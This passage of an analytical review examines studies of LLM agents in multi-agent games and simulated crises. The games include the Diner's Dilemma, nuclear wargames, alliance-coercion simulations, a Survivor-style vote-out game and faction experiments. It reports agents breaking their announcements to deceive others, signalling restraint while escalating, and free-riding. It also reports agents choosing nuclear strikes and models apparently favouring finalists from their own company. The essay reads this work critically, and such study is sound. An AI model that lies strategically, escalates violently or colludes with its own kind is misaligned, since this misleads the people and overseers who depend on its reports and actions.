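In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so misleading the others can easily backfire. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar is fun only if fewer than half the group go, which gives players a reason to mislead one another. Where models broke their announcements most often, their private plans already included more than 90 percent of the breaks. Those plans are self-reports and may not reflect what drove the models' choices. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

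The Diner's Dilemma shows when such a lie pays. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. The payoffs that Shi and colleagues report imply the following amounts for one diner:

| Other diners who order expensive | Payoff for ordering cheap | Payoff for ordering expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 2.0 |

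In any single round, a diner earns 3.8 more by ordering the expensive meal than the cheap one, whatever the others order. This gain does not depend on lying about the order. Announcing "cheap" helps a diner only if it persuades others to order the cheap meal, and the diner earns another 1.2 for each one persuaded.

GPT-5.2 agents promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones in nearly every round. Because they all did this, none gained from lying, and they earned 2.0 each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99 each. Their broken announcements left the whole group better off, so a high rate of broken announcements does not always mean a high rate of betrayal.

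Agents did benefit from lying in some mixed groups. When one Llama agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it averaged 0.82 points per round while they averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as non-binding. As a rough check, if the majority always ordered expensive meals, these averages mean that Llama ordered the cheap meal in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude. Llama was therefore often deceived, but it did not consistently rely on the others' announcements.

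Llama did worse when it heard more promises. When it announced last, after all the others, its average fell to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude. Shi and colleagues found that the gaps in mixed groups appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so Llama did not learn to protect itself.

Claude and GPT-5.2 became honest with each other. In the first round of their mixed games, both usually promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth, they truthfully announced expensive meals, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2.0 because they kept ordering expensive meals instead of cooperating. The incentives had not changed, which suggests that the models chose to lie at first and stopped once nobody believed them.

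The Volunteer's Dilemma is the closest of the six games to the problem of stopping a leader. Everyone loses unless somebody volunteers, but volunteering lowers a player's own payoff, so each player would prefer that another did it. GPT-5.2 broke about 29 percent of its announcements in this game, and only 4.5 percent of those breaks appeared in its private plans. The share of announcements it broke rose from 10 percent in the first round to between 33 and 38 percent by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to free-ride once others had shown they were willing to volunteer.

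A coalition in Diplomacy could fail in the same way without anyone planning to deceive. In the earlier example of a leader with 12 centres, a player gains most by staying home when at least three others are going to fight. A model could sincerely promise to join the fight, receive similar promises from at least three others, and then keep its units at home.

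## Escalation and arms racing in simulated crises

A player whose partners promise help but don't provide it can still build up its own strength. Simulated crises are well suited to studying this because each agent runs a government with military forces. In most of them, however, agents have nobody to ally with, and researchers usually measure how aggressive the agents were rather than whom they were trying to stop.

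### Eight nations and an arms race

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that many later ones build on. Eight agents each governed a nation named after a color. The researchers based the nations loosely on real countries and described some as wanting to change the world order and others as wanting to keep it. All eight agents in a run were copies of one model: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat or GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. These models are now several generations old.

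A run lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and started from one of three scenarios in which the nations were at peace, an invasion had occurred or a cyberattack had occurred. On each turn, an agent wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. It could also send any number of messages. Each action changed figures such as a nation's military capacity and GDP by a fixed amount. GPT-3.5 then summarized the consequences for all the agents before the next turn. The researchers told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

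Afterwards, the researchers sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the run began in peace. The agents tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. In their private reasoning, some justified violent actions as deterrence or as a first strike.

Arming in response to the leading nation's rise is internal balancing, so the arms races are relevant here even though an escalation score does not record who sided with whom. But they are weak evidence of balancing, because the score also does not record what the nations were responding to.

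Eight copies of one model could also arm at the same time simply because they have the same tendencies. Rivera and colleagues released their simulation data, in which every action has a recipient. A researcher could check whether the other nations armed faster as the strongest one grew, and whether they aimed more hostile actions at it than at equally close neighbors.

### Models and national security experts

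Human governments also arm and escalate, so the agents' behavior should be compared with human behavior. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the differences varied by model.

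Payne cites this study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than people. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had a model write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the players' team would do. In the written discussions, the players hardly interacted, and the models could not account for the players' backgrounds and preferences. This is a serious limitation for studying coalitions, whose members have to persuade one another to join a plan that requires sacrifices.

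### A nuclear crisis between two models

Payne's simulation uses newer models and separates what an agent announces from what it does. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a territorial dispute. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and better technology, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

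On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal, which declared what it intended to do, and an actual action, which could be different. Neither side saw the other's signal until the following turn. Both chose from an escalation ladder with 30 rungs. Payne gave each rung a value, but the models saw only the descriptions:

| Value | Number of rungs | What they include |
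|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | 1 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions, air strikes and all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion and threats against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 to 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy cities and a final warning |
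| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

The state on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap. A state won outright if its lead reached 5 points; otherwise, the state ahead at the end won. Nine games could run up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models were told about.

Against the other models, Claude won 8 of its 12 games, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Claude won all 6 of its games without a deadline but only 2 of 6 with one. GPT-5.2 lost all 4 of its games without a deadline but won 6 of 8 with one, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900.

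GPT-5.2's six losses included all four games without a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, this would happen only about 3 percent of the time. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including one in which each side feared a nuclear first strike and one in which defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

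### Signals and surprises

Payne compared each action with the signal that accompanied it:

| Model | Action matched the signal | Action was more aggressive | Action was less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

A match means the two values were within 50 points of each other, a loose standard near the bottom of the ladder. A state that announced limited sanctions (20) and then launched limited air strikes (60) would count as having done what it said.

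In Payne's account, Claude built trust when the stakes were low and then deceived its opponents once the crisis turned nuclear. Its action matched its signal 84 percent of the time when the action was below 200, and was more aggressive than the signal 70 percent of the time when the action was between 200 and 500. But sorting the turns by action would produce some of this pattern even if a model departed from its signals at random, because its most aggressive actions would usually exceed its signals.

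Payne also quotes a passage of Claude's private reasoning as an admission of this strategy. In it, Claude explains why it is escalating further than it expects its opponent to. That is different from planning to escalate further than it signaled, so the passage does not establish that Claude meant to deceive anyone.

In Payne's main example of deception by GPT-5.2, the mismatch between signal and action came from a game rule about accidents. GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns of a game against Gemini building a reputation for restraint. On turn 19, it signaled 725 and chose 725, but the accident rule raised the recorded action to 1000, which is all-out nuclear war.

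Under this rule, any action at 125 or above has a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving up by one to three rungs. Only the state that took the action learns it was an accident. At a 10 percent chance, ten such actions would produce at least one accident about 65 percent of the time. In the actual games, 86 percent had at least one.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario that described the side that struck first as likely to survive and the side that hesitated as facing annihilation. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice raised its action to all-out war, once by three rungs from 725 and once by one rung from 950.

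### Threats, nuclear use and concessions

The next table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of the ladder:

| Model | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both by accident) |

Payne counts any rung at 450 or above as actual use of nuclear weapons and reports that 95 percent of games, or 20 of 21, reached that level. However, the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats, so a state could reach them without using nuclear weapons. Payne counts three cases in which a state threatened strategic attack before either side had crossed the threshold of use. Even if those cases came from three separate games that never went further, at least one side would still have used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games.

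Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made opponents back down. Of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, only 25 percent led the opponent to de-escalate. For actions at 450 or above, the figure was 18 percent.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (6.9 percent of choices). Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

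A simpler explanation is the scoring. A state that chooses a lower rung than its opponent loses territory, so a concession brings defeat closer. A real leader might give up a province to save a city, but the game doesn't reward saving cities. The models did not concede when conceding hardly ever helped them win, which is weaker evidence of what they would do if they had something to save.

The rules alone do not explain how far the models escalated. In a scenario about alliance leadership, Claude and Gemini reached an escalation level of 850 in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going above a nuclear alert (125), although one side was slowly losing territory. These are single games, but they fit the view that a model's disposition affects how far it escalates.

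A crisis between two players cannot show balancing or bandwagoning. When an agent resists its only rival, an observer cannot tell whether it is balancing against a stronger player or just defending itself. Giving in to that rival is surrender rather than bandwagoning, because there is no third player for the two to attack together. Payne's game does not test internal balancing either, because states lose forces in combat and cannot build new ones.

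In the alliance scenario, Payne warned the models that if they appeared weak, four regional partners would defect to the rival, a form of bandwagoning. No agent played those partners, so the game tested how models respond to the warning, not whether a model in the partners' position would defect.

### Advice about nuclear weapons

Although language-model agents can join arms races in simulated crises, they almost never advise a government to pursue nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. Of these, 25 asked whether a country such as Japan, South Korea or Ukraine should pursue nuclear weapons. On those 25, every model advised against it in at least 99 percent of its answers.

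Building nuclear weapons is one of the clearest forms of internal balancing, so this looks like the opposite of what Rivera and colleagues found. But the tasks differ a great deal. Their agents had several ways to act and saw other nations respond over 14 turns. In the benchmark, a model answers a single yes-or-no question about whether to pursue nuclear weapons, and it can't choose to build up conventional forces instead. A model that supports balancing could therefore still answer no because it opposes the spread of nuclear weapons.

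The models disagreed much more about limiting nuclear weapons and their spread. In the 25 arms-control scenarios, GLM-4.7 and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70 percent of the time, while ERNIE 4.5 cooperated in 59 percent of its answers and GPT-5.2 in 56 percent. The limited answer options explain some of the refusals. When the researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions.

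In another 76 scenarios, models recommended how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate in a crisis. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

These rates seem far lower than those in Payne's games, but a game gives a model many chances. His games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in 28 percent of such games:

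1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

In Payne's games, the models reached 450 or higher 64 to 86 percent of the time. Repetition therefore accounts for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The models in Payne's games also faced an escalating opponent and could win by escalating further.

The benchmark is also a reason to be cautious about results from single games. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. Payne's pairs of models seldom played the same scenario more than once, and a second game could have gone quite differently.

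Models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent), although the scenarios were otherwise the same. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The researchers left current alliances out of the scenarios so that they could swap countries, and none of the answers involved consulting an ally. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether models prefer to arm, seek allies or leave the problem to others.

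### Pressure from inside an alliance

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated a case in which the strongest member of an alliance turns on a weaker one. Agents played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American efforts to acquire Greenland. Each game had five rounds, and in each round every agent chose one of eight actions at the same time.

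Their theory concerns when allies will resist the United States together. An ally values defending the rule against coercion, but resisting carries a burden, which the resisters share equally. Suppose an ally gains 6 from taking part, the total burden is 10, and staying quiet is worth 2. Resisting alone is worth 6 − 10, or −4. With one partner it is worth 6 − 5, or 1, which is still less than staying quiet. With two partners it is worth 6 − 3.3, or about 2.7, so the ally should join.

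In the earlier Diplomacy example, a player had less reason to fight the leader when enough others were already fighting. Adl and Williams conclude the opposite because they assume that an ally values taking part and loses less by doing so when others join. If they are right, resistance grows quickly once enough allies take part, but may never begin if each waits for the others.

Adl and Williams measured escalation in their simulation indirectly, by counting how often models chose four of the eight actions: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave an alliance. In the English-language games, these made up 10.7 percent of actions in the basic version. The share rose to 28.6 percent when the prompt presented an American takeover of Greenland as a real possibility, and was 10.9 percent when the prompt stressed Greenland's right to decide its own future.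 All eight models escalated more with the takeover prompt.

These figures combine all six roles. Economic pressure by the United States on Denmark counts as escalation, and so does pressure by Canada on the United States in Denmark's defense. A higher rate could therefore mean more coercion, more resistance or both. None of the eight actions lets agents form an alliance, although they could appeal to institutions such as NATO. A better measure would be the share of hostile actions by NATO and Canada that targeted the United States, compared with the share that targeted Denmark or Greenland.

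The same problem affects the result for Russia. When its prompt described it as a spoiler that benefits from division, overall escalation fell from 22.2 to 16.1 percent. Adl and Williams had expected a rise, and suggest that a visible troublemaker encouraged the others to show restraint. That explanation would fit the idea that an outside threat pulls allies together, but the combined rate does not show which agents changed or whether they supported one another.

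Adl and Williams found that 1,160 of their 3,615 game files appeared to come from a mock program standing in for the models, and they could not classify another 270. Their main analysis uses only the 2,572 files from English games, and 317 of those appeared to be mock runs. Including these runs would have made the effect of the prompt wording look smaller if the mock program ignored the prompts. If the program responded to the prompts, some of the measured effect could come from it rather than from the models.

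The problem is worse for their claim that some models found a peaceful way for the United States to acquire Greenland. They report 58 such games, but 49 were in Danish or Chinese, and they classified none of the games in those languages as real. The other nine were among 2,037 English games, a rate of about 0.4 percent.

### What a third player adds

Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game is much simpler than these crises, so the effect of a third player is easier to see. He ran 320 games, 20 for each of four models in each of four versions, and all the players in a game were copies of one model. War broke out in 65 percent of games with two players and 81.3 percent of games with three. In two-player games, war broke out every time if the players knew which period was the last, and 42.5 percent of the time if they could send messages.

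War could become more common with three players even if each player behaves as before, because one attack is enough to start a war. Suppose every player attacks independently with the same probability, *a*. A two-player game then stays peaceful with probability (1 − *a*)². In the simulations, 35 percent of two-player games stayed peaceful, so 1 − *a* is about 0.59 and *a* is about 0.41. With three players, the chance of peace would be 0.59³, or about 21 percent. War would break out in 79 percent of games, close to the observed 81.3 percent. On this calculation, adding a third player would account for about 14 points of the 16-point increase without any change in behavior.

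The assumption that every player has the same attack rate is wrong, however. GPT-5 almost always went to war and Claude Sonnet never did with two players. Repeating the calculation for each model gives a different answer:

| Model | War with two players | Expected with three if behavior stays the same | Actual with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 96.8% | 100% |
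| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 87.5% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 70.8% | 81.3% |

The extra player now explains only about 6 of the 16 points. It makes little difference for GPT-5, which already fought nearly every time, or for Sonnet, since adding another player that never attacks cannot start a war. The other 10 points, most of them from Sonnet, suggest that the models behaved differently with three players.

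The number of attackers also helps show where the first calculation goes wrong. If every player attacked 41 percent of the time, both players would attack in about 13 of the 80 two-player games, but both attacked in 27. Most of this difference comes from combining aggressive and peaceful models, so it is not good evidence that players coordinated. Using a separate attack rate for each model gives an expected 26 games.

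This explanation does not fit the three-player games. Even with separate rates, it predicts that all three players would attack in about 18 games, but they did so in 33. In the three-player games, 62 percent of players attacked, compared with 49 percent in the two-player games. Adding a player does not automatically raise that share, so the increase is more direct evidence that the models became more willing to attack.

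The structural reading predicts that change, and the models' explanations shifted in the same direction. Chupilkin classified 28 percent of the explanations as precautionary or pre-emptive with two players and 34 percent with three.

The size of the change is uncertain because Sonnet's 20 peaceful games are compatible with a true war rate of up to about 14 percent. If the true rate were that high, adding a third player would raise it to about 20 percent without any change in behavior, so Sonnet's increase to 30 percent may overstate how much its behavior changed. Some of Sonnet's wars may also have begun after the first period. Six of the three-player wars did, and Sonnet fought six wars, so these may be the same games.

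### Known endings and messages

Telling the players about the final period had a larger effect than adding a third player. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but Chupilkin told the players this in only one version. All 80 games in that version ended in war, including all 20 between copies of Sonnet. War began in the first period in 60 of the 80. Several players cited backward induction in their reasoning.

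Deadlines had less uniform effects in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 escalated much further under a deadline, while Claude's typical peak escalation stayed at about 850. A state in these games could also win by being ahead at the end, whereas players in Chupilkin's game could gain an advantage only by attacking first.

Allowing messages reduced war, but probably not because players reassured each other. Players could read each other's messages only after the first period, and 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in that period. In the version without messages, 51 wars began in the first period. Nearly all of the reduction therefore happened before anyone had read a message. The players may have held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because the instructions about messages made cooperation seem more appropriate.

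Messages may still have helped keep the peace after a peaceful first period, but there was little room for improvement. Even without messages, only one of the 29 games that were peaceful in the first period later ended in war. Some GPT-5 players proposed that players announce any attack one period in advance. Such a rule could make surprise attacks less tempting if players followed it, but the game did not enforce it.

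Only one player attacked in 27 of the 34 wars (79 percent) that still occurred with messages, compared with 48 percent of wars without them. A player that waited in the hope of talking could therefore still suffer the worst outcome, which is a problem for any coalition that has to survive long enough for its members to start negotiating.

The game cannot show balancing because it has no leading player and no alliances. Attacks have no target, so two players who attack in the same period are not joining forces against the third, and players can send messages only in the two-player version. Chupilkin suggests coalition formation as a future extension. Testing for balancing would require making one player stronger than the other two and letting players choose whom to attack.

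## Whether agents form factions or collude

Unlike Chupilkin's game, a vote-out game lets agents choose targets and allies every round, so groups can form. If they do, a leader with loyal followers will be harder to stop.

### A game of votes and juries

Murphy modeled Agent Island on the television show *Survivor*. Seven agents, each running on a different model, play under code names. Each of the first five rounds has three stages:

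1. Every agent picks another agent for a private conversation.
2. Every agent makes a public speech about why it should stay in the game.
3. Every agent secretly votes against one of the others, and whoever gets the most votes leaves.

The last two players then make a final speech, and the five eliminated agents vote for the winner. As in the vote-out game described earlier, a player who betrays an ally may later have that ally as a juror. Murphy's data cover 999 games and 49 models.

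GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 percent. If every player had an equal chance of winning, it would have won about 22 games, or one in seven. Murphy gives each model a skill rating, and a model's predicted chance of winning a game is its rating divided by the sum of all the players' ratings. GPT-5.5 had the highest rating, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10.

Its rivals had good reason to vote it out. Suppose the last three players are GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 (rated 0.81) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.26). If the ratings are a fair guide to a final between two players, the weaker models' chances are:

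| Model | Chance of beating GPT-5.5 in the final | Chance of beating the other weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 24% |

Both models would do five or six times better if GPT-5.5 left, and their two votes are enough to remove it. Every player has to vote against somebody, so the two models also give up little by choosing GPT-5.5, unlike players who attack the leader in Diplomacy. Balancing should therefore be easy in Agent Island if the players can tell who is strongest.

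The other players eliminated GPT-5.5, the strongest player, less often than they would have by voting at random. It had to survive five votes to win, so it must have reached the final in at least 45 percent of its games. With random voting, it would have reached the final in only 29 percent (two in seven).

The other agents may not have known that GPT-5.5 was the strongest player. Code names hid which model was which, and the agents remembered only the current game. The game has no supply centres to count, as Diplomacy does, and a player who is good at persuading others may also be good at seeming harmless. GPT-5.5's record therefore fits ignorance of its strength at least as well as a failure to balance against it. Showing the agents each player's past win rate would help separate the two explanations. If they still spared GPT-5.5, ignorance could not be the reason.

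In one game that Murphy published in part, agents reacted to a group rather than to a single leader. With five players left, XTFR had agreements with both PXBB and ZJLW not to vote against each other. QSZX accused XTFR and PXBB of coordinating because their speeches used nearly the same phrases. PXBB said it had made agreements with several players but did not belong to a voting bloc. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW then all voted against QSZX, who left the game.

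QSZX's ally, FDDZ, believed the accusation. It voted against ZJLW, which it saw as the link holding the other three together, while QSZX voted against XTFR. FDDZ's vote comes close to balancing, because it was meant to break up the strongest group. But FDDZ and QSZX would have lost by three votes to two even if they had chosen the same target. PXBB and XTFR later voted out FDDZ and then ZJLW, and PXBB won.

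At least two players acted together against outsiders for two rounds, then dropped their partner when only three players were left. Murphy does not identify the models in this game, so it is unclear whether the allies came from the same company.

### Votes for a finalist from the same company

To test for favoritism, Murphy looked at finals between models from two different companies. The question was whether a finalist got more votes from jurors made by its own company than from other jurors:

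| Finalist's company | Extra support from the company's own jurors (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | 0.178 |
| All companies | 8.3 | below 0.001 |

If half of the other jurors voted for OpenAI's finalists, for example, about 66 percent of OpenAI's own jurors would too. The overall figure of 8.3 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.7 to 11.8. It comes from 3,601 juror-finalist pairings, or roughly 1,800 votes, since each juror chooses between two finalists.

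Murphy describes the preference as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI, but only OpenAI's figure is clearly different from zero. Google's figure has a standard error of about 7 points, too large to show that its models have a stronger preference than Anthropic's. Anthropic's models may also have a preference, since their p-value implies a range of about −2 to 9 points, which includes the overall average.

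A preference of this size would rarely decide a game. Suppose four of the five jurors are equally likely to vote either way. They split two to two in three-eighths of games, and the fifth juror decides the winner only in those games. If the preference makes the fifth juror 8.3 points more likely to vote for one finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises by about 3 points, or by about 6 with OpenAI's larger figure. This would explain little of GPT-5.5's success unless several jurors came from OpenAI.

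OpenAI's figure may also partly reflect good judgment. The three highest-rated players were all OpenAI models. If strong players are better at recognizing good play, OpenAI's jurors would support OpenAI's finalists more than other jurors do, even if they had no bias toward their own company. Murphy's comparison adjusts for how popular each company's finalists are overall, but not for differences in how well jurors judge. One way to test this explanation would be to check whether the strongest jurors from other companies also tend to support OpenAI's finalists.

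Evidence of a faction would be agents from one company choosing each other for private talks, or sparing each other in elimination votes when that hurt their own chances. A preference in the final vote can exist without a faction. Murphy leaves to later work whether clusters of collaborating models emerge, but the published logs contain the conversations and votes needed to find out. Murphy also warns that the agents received no reward for winning, so they might behave differently when more is at stake.

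### Factions that follow a label

Del Giudice and colleagues designed two games in which agents have no reason to form factions, because the whole group succeeds or fails together. In Leader Election, at least three-quarters of the agents must vote for the same leader. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one another until the number remaining equals the number in the group's smallest model family. Each removal needs about two-thirds of the vote.

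Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents, drawn from three, four or five families of open-weight models such as Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In every round, each agent voted, then sent its vote and a short message to two other agents it chose. The researchers varied what the agents could see about one another. Some groups saw each agent's true model family, some saw family names shuffled so that every one was false, some saw colors instead of names, and some saw no labels. The researchers ran each version 50 times.

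A group had to pass two kinds of test to count as factional. One was whether agents followed others with the same label more than those with a different label. If Ann sends her vote to Ben in ten rounds, and Ben casts the same vote in the next round six times, Ann's rate with Ben is 60 percent. The researchers averaged these rates over same-label pairs and over different-label pairs, then divided the first average by the second. Pairs that never communicated counted as zero, so the ratio also rises when agents write mostly to others with the same label. In nine-agent groups with three agents per family and true labels, the ratio was about 2.5 in Leader Election and 4.7 in Exclusion.

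The other test was whether the group split into communities that matched the labels. A program that could not see the labels sorted the agents by how often they adopted each other's votes. The researchers then scored how well the resulting communities matched the labels, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning a perfect match. These are the scores for nine agents, with three per family:

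| What the agents saw | What the score compares the communities with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled colors | Colors shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colors | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

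Across both games and all group sizes, factions appeared in all 24 settings with true or shuffled family names, in every setting with color labels, and in none of the 12 settings without labels. When the family names were false, the agents split into groups according to those names.

These divisions made the groups perform worse. On average, true labels lowered the success rate from 96 to 81 percent, so failures became almost five times as common. The groups also took 30 percent more rounds and generated 55 percent more text. The success rates evidently leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where only 8 of 100 runs without labels succeeded and no run with labels did.

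The voting rules help explain the harm. A candidate needs seven votes to lead a nine-agent group. If the group has three families of three, two families voting together have only six votes, so the election fails unless at least one agent from every family supports the same candidate.

These factions could also form because agents use labels to coordinate, not because they are loyal to their families. The candidates in Leader Election are equally good, so a label gives agents a simple rule for choosing, such as "elect a Gemma". If agents with different labels settle on different rules, the group divides even if no agent is loyal to its family. This would also explain why meaningless colors divided the groups so easily. An experimenter could test this by announcing that the group wins only if it elects an agent from a particular family. Agents that used labels only to coordinate would all accept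 this, while loyal agents from the other families might resist.

The researchers also had groups answer difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test. The agents again elected a leader, whose answer became the group's answer. Labels produced factions here too, and groups with true labels gave correct answers about 10 percent less often than groups without labels. Factions can therefore form even when there is an objectively right answer, but the agents still had to choose a leader, so they could have used the labels to coordinate.

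### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Murphy found that models preferred others from the same company, even though the players had code names. Del Giudice and colleagues found no factions when agents had no labels, even though each family in their groups consisted of copies of a single model. If models naturally side with their own kind, identical copies should do so more readily than the different models from one company in Agent Island.

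The findings differ partly because Del Giudice and colleagues set a stricter standard. A slight preference for one's own model family could easily fail one of their four statistical tests but still show up in Murphy's roughly 1,800 votes.

Their results contain hints of such a preference. All 12 scores without labels in the two main games were slightly above zero, between 0.02 and 0.08. If the hidden families made no difference, each score would have had a roughly even chance of being negative, and all 12 would be positive only about once in 4,000 times. Copies of one model may also vote alike without influencing each other, which would raise the scores a little.

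The researchers separately measured the probability that each agent's model assigned to casting the same vote as another agent. Without labels, Gemma in Exclusion and GPT-OSS in Leader Election slightly favored matching the votes of agents from their own model family. GPT-OSS's preference disappeared when the researchers replaced Gemma with another model, so it was not a stable trait. Both experiments are therefore compatible with a weak preference for an agent's own family, but visible labels can override that preference or have a much larger effect.

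One possible cause is the shared taste suggested earlier, since models from the same company probably learn from similar data and ratings. Taste could matter more in Agent Island, where jurors compare two long speeches about how each finalist played, than in Leader Election, where agents exchange short messages about candidates who have no particular merits.

A model might also recognize its own family's writing. Del Giudice and colleagues found that models could predict messages from their own family slightly better than messages from others, with or without labels. No factions formed without labels, so clues in the writing were not enough to divide these groups. The researchers argue that the difference in prediction is too small to explain the factions, but this is a weaker argument because a small difference per letter can add up over a message. The larger models in Agent Island may be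 better at noticing such clues.

An experimenter could have one model rewrite every final speech in the same style before the jurors read it, to test whether jurors prefer finalists from their own company because they like the arguments or because they recognize the style. If the preference remained, the jurors would be responding to the arguments.

Differences in stakes explain less. A juror in Agent Island can follow its preferences without harming itself, while an agent in Leader Election that ignores a good proposal makes failure more likely for everyone, including itself. Agents still divided once they could see labels, despite that risk.

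Neither experiment shows whether agents would protect a leader who belongs to their own group. A direct test would show company names to the players in Agent Island and check whether they spared a strong player from their own company when removing it would improve their chances of winning.

### "Tribes" of agents that never met

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) report that "tribalism" emerges among capable agents. They ran 43 versions of the El Farol Bar game, in which three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource. If the agents requested more units than the resource could supply, the system overloaded and every agent that had made a request lost a point. The agents could not communicate and knew nothing about who the others were.

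The "tribes" are categories that the researchers made afterwards. They measured how each of the 154 agents behaved, for example how often it made requests, and had a standard clustering program divide the agents into three sets:

| Name of the set | Share of agents | Rounds in which the average member made a request |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% |

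Most members of a set never played in the same run, so they could not have helped one another. They form a group only in the sense that drivers sorted by speed do. The number of sets is also weak evidence of natural divisions, because the program divides any data into as many sets as the researcher asks for.

Much of the sorting of agents into sets reflects their prompts. Mori and Johnson told some agents that they were optimistic, cautious or inclined to follow trends. About three-quarters of the optimists and trend-followers ended up in the Opportunistic set, and 58 percent of the cautious agents ended up in the Conservative one. When three optimists shared a resource that could serve only one of them, they overloaded it in 89 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for three cautious agents.

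The claim that smarter agents do worse because they form tribes is even weaker. In games with four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 percent. Agents that decided by coin flip would overload it in about 31 percent of rounds. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other settings varied between these runs, so model size may not be the cause of the difference.

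Mori and Johnson's figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload in these games requires at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent means the average agent contributed to one in at least 54 percent of rounds. But they place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-player runs with large models in the Aggressive set, whose members averaged only 21 percent. Unless these were different runs, one of the figures must be wrong.

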